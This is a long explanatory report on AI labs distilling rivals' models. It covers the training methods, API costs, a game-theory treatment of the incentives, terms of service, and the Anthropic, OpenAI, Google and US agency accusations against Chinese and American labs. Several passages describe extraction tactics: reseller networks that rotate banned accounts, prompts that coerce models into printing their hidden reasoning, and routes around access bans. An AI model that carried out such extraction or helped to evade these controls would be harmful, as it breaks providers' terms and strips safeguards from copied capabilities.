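# Why AI Labs Train on Rivals' Reasoning, and What It Does to Competition, Safety and Secrecy

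## What distillation and reasoning traces are

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies have used it for years to turn a large model into a smaller one that is faster and cheaper to run. It works just as well when the teacher belongs to another company. A leading lab, one whose models are at or near the highest capability available, normally sells access through an API, the paid interface through which outside programs send prompts to a model and receive its outputs. A follower, a lab with less capable models that is trying to catch up, can send questions to the leading lab's model, store the replies and train its own model on them.

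Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Labs trying to catch up value it as training material, and most leading labs now withhold it.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The three worked at Google, where the most accurate models were often too slow to serve to millions of users, and they wanted to transfer what such a model had learned to a small one, called the student. They started from the fact that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every class. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability of "carrot", and that ratio contains information about how the model generalises. A student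 trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get that information.

The classifier first computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the two wrong classes hardly affect training. At $T=5$ they become 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from the probabilities of the wrong classes too.

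To distil, the developer runs teacher and student on the same inputs at the same high temperature and adjusts the student until its probabilities $q_i$ approach the teacher's probabilities $p_i$. Where the developer also knows the correct labels, a second term rewards the student for getting them right at temperature 1:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{labels}}$$

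Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight $\lambda$ on the labels. The gradients from the softened probabilities shrink as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the relative weight of the two terms.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single bias term, though they tuned that term on the test set, so the figure is somewhat flattering. During training, the small network's only information about 3s came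 from the probabilities the large network gave to 3 when shown other digits.

### Training on text from an API

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. API customers receive the chosen tokens but not the full set of probabilities behind each choice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this makes the 2015 technique impossible with a teacher behind an API. The newsletter suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what labs do today.

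What they do is mostly supervised fine-tuning: training a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Each token counts as the one right choice, and every alternative counts as equally wrong. The student sees that the teacher wrote "hence" and gets no hint that "therefore" was nearly as likely. In the terms of the BMW example, it is back to learning from labels.

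Quantity makes up for part of this loss, since one reply can run to thousands of tokens and a buyer can collect millions of replies. For comparison, the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an openly documented research model, held 20 billion tokens. But Interconnects reports many cases in which outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and treats this as a research problem in its own right.

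### An answer, a summary and a trace

How much a model can learn from a reply depends on which parts the buyer can see. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Given the vectors $\vec a=(1,2)$ and $\vec b=(-3,2)$, the secondary-school problem is to find the number $k$ for which $k\vec a+\vec b$ points in the same or opposite direction as $\vec a-3\vec b$.

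OpenAI shows its customers the answer and a reasoning summary, which is a short digest of the trace. It withholds the trace itself, and a trace withheld from users is called hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore printed a stand-in written by another model, and the last row below describes that stand-in.

| Text | What it contains | What a student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The vectors $(k-3,\,2k+2)$ and $(10,-4)$, the condition $\frac{k-3}{10}=\frac{2k+2}{-4}$, and the solution $k=-\frac13$ | The result, and a clean derivation to imitate on similar problems |
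| Reasoning summary | A plan in the first person: compute both vectors, set them in proportion, solve the equations | The order of the stages, without the calculations |
| Reasoning trace | The question restated; the recollection that parallel vectors are multiples of each other; the equation $k\vec a+\vec b=\lambda(\vec a-3\vec b)$; the solution; a check that a negative $\lambda$ is allowed; a search for further solutions | How to get from an unfamiliar question to a plan, and what to check before stopping |

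The summary is a poor guide even to this easy problem. It garbles the first step as computing "k as a + b", and much of the rest is assurances that everything will be clear. The answer is more useful here because GPT-5.4 mini included its derivation. If the model had returned only $k=-\frac13$, a student could have learned almost nothing about method from it, though a bare result can still serve as an answer key.

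On harder problems the texts differ much more in length. OpenAI bills customers for the hidden tokens, so Zhang and colleagues could work out the traces' length without seeing them. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter of the trace's length. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning, wrote traces averaging about 6,100 tokens on a mix of mathematics, science and programming problems. Genuine traces are also messier than the stand-in, with backtracking and dead ends.

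### Where a rival's outputs can enter training

Developers build a reasoning model in stages, and often go back to repeat one. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It acquires language and general knowledge this way, but doesn't yet answer questions reliably. A rival's model can help even at this stage, by cleaning and rewriting documents. According to Interconnects, most distillation is benign work of this sort, in which a lab uses many tokens from somebody else's model to get a few good ones for training.

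Supervised fine-tuning comes next. This stage can use a rival's text most directly, because the student can be trained to reproduce it. For a reasoning model, each example consists of a prompt, a trace and an answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes several ways to gather these examples. The lab training the student can ask the teacher for step-by-step reasoning along with each answer. It can also submit draft reasoning and ask the teacher to criticise and improve it, so that the corrections show how the teacher would have approached the problem.

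The last stage is reinforcement learning, which means training a model on its own attempts and rewarding those that score well. The model tries the same problem many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Formally, training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward. The subscript holds the difference from supervised fine-tuning. The text $y$ now comes from the student $p_S$, whereas in fine-tuning it came from the teacher. A follower cannot buy these attempts. Interconnects adds that generating them takes most of the computing power that reinforcement learning consumes, so a lab with a large store of bought traces still has to pay for this stage itself.

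A follower can buy the reward by having the rival's model grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria and explain each grade. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a less direct method, in which the follower trains a separate model to tell the student's replies from the teacher's and rewards the student whenever that model fails. A program can also check the student's work against an answer bought from the rival, so even a bare $k=-\frac13$ is useful.

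### What owners permit and what they forbid

None of this is improper in itself. Leading labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Interconnects credits this practice with much of Claude Sonnet's success at a time when Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was outperforming the larger Claude Opus.

If the licence allows it, a lab may also use another company's open-weight model as a teacher, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Other owners attach conditions. Meta, for instance, requires the word "Llama" in the name of any model derived from Llama 4. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these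 terms. Anyone running an open-weight teacher can also read its probabilities, which makes the 2015 method available again.

Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner forbids. The labs prefer stronger language, such as "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation". The Frontier Model Forum defines adversarial distillation as often involving "covert or indirect access" by malicious actors who see only the teacher's outputs and train a student on them to replicate the teacher's capabilities, often in breach of the developer's terms. This definition is loose, because "often" leaves open whether a breach is necessary, and calling the actors malicious assumes a motive that nobody can determine from a list of prompts. It is easier to check whether the owner has given permission. The Forum concedes that every method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection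 hard.

The leading labs have all refused it in writing:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves.
- OpenAI's agreement for businesses, in its version of May 2025, forbids using outputs to develop models that compete with its products. It makes exceptions for customising OpenAI's own models through its paid services and for classifiers and similar tools that the customer keeps in-house. It also counts "model extraction" as reverse engineering, which it prohibits separately.
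- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, contain the same ban on competing models and add one on extracting outputs automatically.
- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developing models that compete with the service, as well as any attempt to extract or replicate the underlying model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both assign ownership of the outputs to the customer, who promises not to use them to compete with the lab. The restriction applies equally to American and Chinese customers, but its scope is uncertain because OpenAI's agreement does not define what it means to compete. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already contained the restriction. According to Interconnects, American academics and builders of open models worried about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, then stopped worrying when no lab took action against the smaller developers.

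### The labs and their models

The American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) appear most often as teachers. They keep the weights of their main models private. The followers include five Chinese companies that have released open-weight models: DeepSeek (R1, released in January 2025), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax (M series), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation. But Meta and Amazon also publish open-weight models, and an American lab that is behind has the same reason to look at a stronger rival's outputs.

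The usual measure of how far one lab is behind another is the capability gap, the time it takes to match the other's earlier score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, computed this gap for 3 December 2026 using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which put it 177 days behind. These figures compare only public releases, and a lab may have had an equally strong model privately for some time before releasing it.

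## Why a lab would train on a rival's reasoning

A lab that is 93 or 177 days behind can catch up the way the leader got ahead, by hiring researchers, buying chips, collecting data and running experiments. It can also skip some of that work by buying the leader's outputs and training on them. All sides accept that this is tempting. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation that Chinese companies have distilled American models, but the same statement calls distillation widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

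### What the follower saves

Training on a rival's outputs saves a lab the most when it is starting from nothing. To teach a model to operate a computer, a lab needs tasks, software for the model to practise in and a way to score its attempts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, argues that a lab without these can make very large gains quickly by training on a stronger model's outputs. The advantage of using a particular leader's model shrinks as other models acquire the skill. In February 2026, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any competitor at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools, but he expected the gap to narrow within months. In mathematics, a follower could already choose from many models to train on. Followers therefore have the most reason to return to a leader's API when a new skill appears.

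Borrowed examples also help a lab that intends to do most of its training by reinforcement learning. That method can only reinforce successes, and a beginner rarely succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and gets 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model has a $p=0.1\%$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1.6%, so almost every set of attempts has no correct solution to learn from. If fine-tuning on a rival's worked solutions raises $p$ to 10%, that chance becomes 81%, and the lab can then continue with its own training.

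Another reason is access to computing power. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". The leading lab has already paid to train the teacher model and generates every reply on its own chips, so a customer who buys replies is in effect renting those chips. This matters most to labs that have money but cannot get enough chips, as is true of many Chinese labs under American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert considers it much easier to get into a forbidden API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. The export rules do little to stop API access. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Fortune (2026).

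Epoch AI adds that most ways of saving compute don't help a follower catch up, because the leaders can use them too. If a new algorithm makes every lab twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Training on a stronger model's outputs can help a follower catch up, because those outputs are most useful to labs that don't have a model that strong.

Using a rival's model as a grader is cheap, because grading uses mostly input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so reading a 6,000-token attempt and writing a 200-token verdict would cost 3.5 cents. Thinking Machines, an American lab, generated over 30 million attempts in the reinforcement learning of its first model. Having Opus grade that many at that rate would cost about $1 million. Anthropic accused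 DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used it live during reinforcement learning, because the requests came from too many scattered accounts. A lab could still collect grades in advance and train its own grader on them.

### What 16 million exchanges would cost

The same prices allow an estimate for distillation on a large scale. In the accusations of February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That gives a total of

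$$16.4\text{ million}\times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion} \quad\text{to}\quad 16.4\text{ million}\times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion}$$

The bill depends on how many of these tokens Claude read and how many it wrote.

| Mix of tokens | Average price per million | 164 billion tokens | 410 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input | $5 | $0.8 million | $2.1 million |
| 80% input, 20% output | $9 | $1.5 million | $3.7 million |
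| All output | $25 | $4.1 million | $10.3 million |

The middle row's split between input and output is an assumption, but agentic coding probably has a similar one, because the model reads files and program results at every step and writes comparatively little. Much of what it reads is repeated from the step before, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives a price of $0.50 per million tokens for input that Anthropic's servers have already stored. If all the input in the middle row qualified for that price, the total would drop to between $0.9 million and $2.2 million, plus a storage charge.

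These are list prices, and the labs may have paid something else. As Lambert points out, Anthropic did not disclose whether the exchanges went through the API, the chat app or its coding tool Claude Code, and subscriptions to the last two have their own prices. A cheaper teacher would also be good enough for many purposes. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $3 and $15, which would cut every figure in the table by 40%. Teachers are also getting both better and cheaper. Anthropic now charges $4 and $20 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

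For this money the buyer gets 8 to 20 times as many tokens as the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That somewhat overstates the amount of useful text, because a student learns mainly to reproduce what the teacher wrote. With one token in five coming from Claude, 33 to 82 billion tokens remain, and filtering would remove more. The buyer may also have to pay for reasoning that the owner hides. Even so, a few million dollars is enough to buy the material for a set like Olmo's.

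Generating the data in-house does not clearly cost more than buying it through a rival's API. Lambert reports that the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, on a government supercomputer and on cloud credits from a research programme. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a million hours cost $2 million, which is of the same order as the API bill. But a million GPU-hours means running a thousand chips for six weeks, and a follower that is short of chips would have to take them away from its own experiments. With an API, it can pay as it goes without setting chips aside. More importantly, the Olmo team could generate text only with models it was able to run. If a follower wants outputs from a better model than any it can obtain, it has to go to that model's owner, however much hardware it rents.

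### The decision as a game

The follower's choice can be written as an inequality. It gains by distilling if

$$v\,m > c + pF$$

where $m$ is the number of months it expects to gain, $v$ the value of a month, $c$ the cost of access and of the staff who turn the outputs into training data, $p$ the probability of punishment and $F$ the loss if punishment comes. Suppose that $c$ is $4 million and that a month is worth $10 million to the company. One month gained then leaves $6 million to spare. If the chance of punishment is 10%, only a penalty above $60 million would deter it.

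The least certain quantity is $m$. Outputs from the wrong teacher can make a student worse, so the months gained can be negative. The penalty is also uncertain, but it has been light so far. A lab that loses its accounts can open new ones. The US Commerce Department has held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, although an interagency committee judged the company a national security risk. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Penalties may get heavier. A White House memo in April 2026 called the alleged efforts of Chinese companies "unacceptable", and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

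The leader has to compare the profit $R$ that it would lose by closing its API with the damage that closing would prevent. If distillation reduces the value of its lead by $E$, and a share $s$ of this would happen anyway because followers can learn from other leading labs, it should close only if

$$(1-s)E > R$$

Most labs are ahead of their rivals in some areas and behind in others. In this example, two such labs, A and B, each gain 5 from training on the other's outputs, pay 1 in costs and expected penalties, and lose 6 if the other trains on theirs. The numbers are arbitrary. A's result comes first in each cell.

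| | B abstains | B trains on A's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A trains on B's outputs** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

Distilling leaves A better off by 4 whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore distil and end up with −2, though each would have got 0 if neither had distilled. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because each lab loses more from being copied (6) than it gains from distilling (4). If each lost only 3, both would end up with +1 and be better off than if neither had distilled.

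A lab can easily write a ban on learning from its models into its terms of service, and the ban raises the penalty rivals can expect if they do it anyway. Each lab does best if it imposes such a ban while still learning from its rivals' models.

### Why a leader keeps its API open

For Anthropic, $R$ is very large. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that business customers provided 80% of the company's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. The API is the largest sales channel, according to Inter Capital, an investment firm. Blocking a few suspicious buyers from the API would not make Anthropic safe, because the February accusations covered about 24,000 accounts, with an average of roughly 690 exchanges each. With the mix in the middle row of the price table, an account with that many exchanges would have used between $60 and $155 worth of Claude,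 about what an individual developer might spend.

The share $s$ is probably also large. If Anthropic withdrew, both followers and Anthropic's paying customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Lambert accepts that a lab worried enough about distillation could restrict its best models to its own products, but he expects no leading lab to give up its API soon. Even that restriction would not fully prevent distillation, because users can save the text that a chat app or coding tool shows them.

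Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs before writing *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), suggests another reason for tolerance. He argues that a country that wants to keep a competitor behind might do well to let some distillation happen, because a student depends on its teacher. An email to staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lends this some support. When Anthropic cut off xAI's engineers in January 2026, cofounder Tony Wu conceded that productivity would suffer, but added that "it really forces us to develop our own coding products and models" (quoted in Storyboard18). Xu acknowledges, however, that resourceful students do overtake their teachers, as Claude Sonnet once overtook Claude Opus.

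Leading labs therefore try to reduce $E$ without giving up much of $R$. They can hide the reasoning trace, so that a rival learns less from each exchange. They can keep their strongest model to themselves or offer it only to selected customers, as Epoch AI notes. They can also refuse to serve particular competitors. The best-documented refusals are between American companies.

### American labs as students

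When Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that "generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, according to the New York Times report that TechRound cites. He later told the court that using other AIs to "validate" one's own was standard practice. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the exchange perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. The testimony does not establish how much xAI used OpenAI's technology or how much doing so helped xAI's models.

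xAI seems to have learned from Anthropic too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarises a report by The Information that xAI did so for months. After Anthropic revoked its access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. This rests on one outlet's reporting, whereas Musk spoke under oath. If it is right, an American company with plenty of chips got round a ban much as the Chinese labs are accused of doing.

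Musk's companies are not the only ones to have lost access to a rival's models:

- In June 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf at less than five days' notice, while OpenAI was trying to buy it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, as The State of AI recounts.
- That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of the release of GPT-5, and Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, according to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*. OpenAI described its use as testing and "industry standard". The American Bazaar adds that Anthropic kept access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and that OpenAI complained that its own API was still available to Anthropic.
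- In January 2026, Anthropic shut out xAI, whose engineers had been reaching Claude through Cursor, a popular coding program. VentureBeat reported that the restriction was meant to stop rival labs from training systems to compete with Claude Code.
- In August 2026, after SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed date, and would not provide its coming model Astra at all. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the company cited Musk's testimony as an admission that xAI had broken its terms, and remarked that xAI's own terms were similar.

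Fear of distillation explains only part of this. Windsurf lost access to Claude because of who might buy Windsurf, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on Claude. The Cursor decision also served OpenAI commercially because, according to the market research firm IDC (2026), it removed a leading alternative to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic made the opposite choice and promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. It had more to lose from a quarrel, since Cursor brings Claude many users and Anthropic rents a good part of SpaceX's computing capacity, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reported in May.

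American labs also learn from Chinese models, in this case with permission. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The company says it began the later stages of training with supervised fine-tuning on examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This step used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) singled out the use of Chinese data as the intriguing part of the launch.

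Moonshot had invited such use by releasing the trained weights so that others could "explore, refine, and deploy" them (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). The episode shows why a quick start is valuable. The Next Web (2026) reported that Thinking Machines needed about nine months to reach the market, against roughly three years for Anthropic and five for OpenAI, though a company founded in 2025 could also draw on years of published research. Meta, which has far more money than Thinking Machines, seems to have wanted a quick start too. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Decoder, it used the open-weight models Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Qwen from Alibaba in training a model codenamed Avocado, which it planned to keep closed.

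*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a paradox. An American startup may not train on outputs from GPT or Claude, but it may train on outputs from a Chinese model whose makers are accused of doing exactly that. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from Claude. Sequoia proposes that leading labs sell training rights to vetted companies, with a delay, for defined capabilities and under audit. In the game, a sale can work only at a price above the leader's loss and below the buyer's gain. No such price exists when the loss is 6 and the gain is 5, but the delay and restrictions would make the loss smaller. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes a more drastic proposal from the analyst Ben Thompson, who wants Congress to ban terms of service that forbid distillation,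 at least for American companies. That would remove the penalty but leave the leader uncompensated. Sequoia funds startups, which would benefit from either change.

### Which Chinese labs need the shortcut

The incentive is stronger for some followers than for others, and Xu attributes the difference between Chinese labs to data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs that Anthropic accused in February, are all independent companies. Other labs belong to large technology firms and can use their parent companies' data. Qwen can draw on Alibaba's data, Seed on ByteDance's videos, and MiMo on data from Xiaomi's devices. Xu compares this with Google, which can train Gemini on YouTube. In Xu's account, the independent labs turn to distillation out of something close to desperation, and they most want reasoning traces for particular skills.

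Chinese labs also have few places to buy alternative training data. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor millions of dollars for data that software engineers and management consultants have labelled or evaluated. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told Xu's group that it gave up on Chinese vendors because the quality was poor. Xu therefore rejects the common view that China's large population and supposedly lax privacy rules give its labs plenty of data. That is true of data on manufacturing and supply chains, but much less so of the general knowledge and office work that a leading model has to learn.

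In the essay, published on 16 June 2026, Xu allowed that the big firms might distil too, but noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them. Eight days later, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest distillation campaign it had found so far, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

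If the accusation is correct, a lab's ownership is a poor guide to whether it distils. Xu's weaker claim, that a lab inside a large firm could manage better without the shortcut, may still be true. But a lab may want the shortcut even if it doesn't need it. Online shopping records are little help in teaching a model to write software, and at the prices and token counts used above, 28.8 million exchanges would cost between $2.6 million and $6.5 million, a trivial sum for Alibaba.

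## The case that copying drives catch-up and must be stopped

On 23 February 2026, four months before it accused Alibaba, Anthropic accused three other Chinese labs of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. Besides complaining that the labs had broken its terms, Anthropic argued that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they take from American models. Officials and researchers in Washington have since adopted this view, often in stronger words, and want the government to act on it.

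### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab that wants it has to go through a reseller. The resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

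MiniMax generated most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic identified the company from the requests' metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

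Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude came through hundreds of accounts of different kinds, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata from the exchanges matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot wanted examples of agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use. Later, it concentrated on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

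DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic described its methods in more detail. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced it. This yields a plausible trace, though not the one that led to the answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that censors would accept, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. That use has little to do with catching up. The accounts synchronized their requests and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to individual researchers.

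All this is better evidence of who sent the requests than of how they used the replies. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would look harmless coming from an ordinary customer. Anthropic says that tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, sent from coordinated accounts, exposed the labs. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check how much of the traffic fits that description. It also did not say which replies were used to train which model, or how much any model improved.

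Anthropic's claims met a cool reception. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its own training data. That makes it awkward for the company to complain about copying, but has no bearing on whether its account is accurate. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three labs, though one might have put the logs before a court.

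### OpenAI, Google and the federal agencies

OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek eleven days before, in a memo of 12 February to the House Select Committee on China. The company described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to the Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026). It also warned that copies often lose the original's safeguards. NDTV reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the practice part of a Chinese playbook to "steal, copy, and kill".

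Google published its own findings on the same day. Google Cloud described "reasoning trace coercion", in which someone tries to make Gemini print its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one such campaign. The senders wanted Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. SecurityBrief Asia adds that Google recognised the activity in real time and protected the traces, so the prompt count probably overstates how much reasoning the senders obtained.

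Google attributed the attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies "globally", without naming any company or country. People often overlook this. For example, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks (Mahmood's written testimony). Two weeks later, Musk testified about xAI's own distillation of OpenAI's models.

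In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from others.

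The advisory supplies some of what Anthropic left out, because it names which models were used to train which others. For example, the agencies state that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. But some of these pairings cannot be right as stated. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion. The models listed as sources for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's freely licensed models.

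The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but they give no measurement of its effect on any model. They also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and improve its own software. That may also break Anthropic's terms, but it is different from training on Claude's replies, and it may account for some of the 13 million exchanges.

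### The argument about export controls

Anthropic has consistently supported American export controls on advanced chips, and it presented its findings as a defence of them. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips than American ones, yet their models have stayed close behind. Many people conclude that the controls have failed and that good engineering can make up for missing hardware.
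2. In fact, the labs owe much of this progress to the outputs of American models, and until the leading labs disclosed it, outsiders could not see this.
3. The labs' speed therefore does not show that engineering can replace chips. Without copying, they would be further behind, as the controls intended.
4. Extracting and using outputs on a large scale itself takes advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as independent training.
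5. Copying passes on dangerous capabilities without the safeguards, and once a lab publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Governments therefore have reason to stop the copying itself as well as restricting chips.

In *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expect the gains from copying to compound. A model that has learned from a rival's worked solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it learns more from that stage too, and the next model starts out more capable. The gains also spread, because once one Chinese lab has trained a model this way and released its weights, the others can learn from it freely. A few months' advantage could matter far more than it does today if AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, which may happen soon.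 MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

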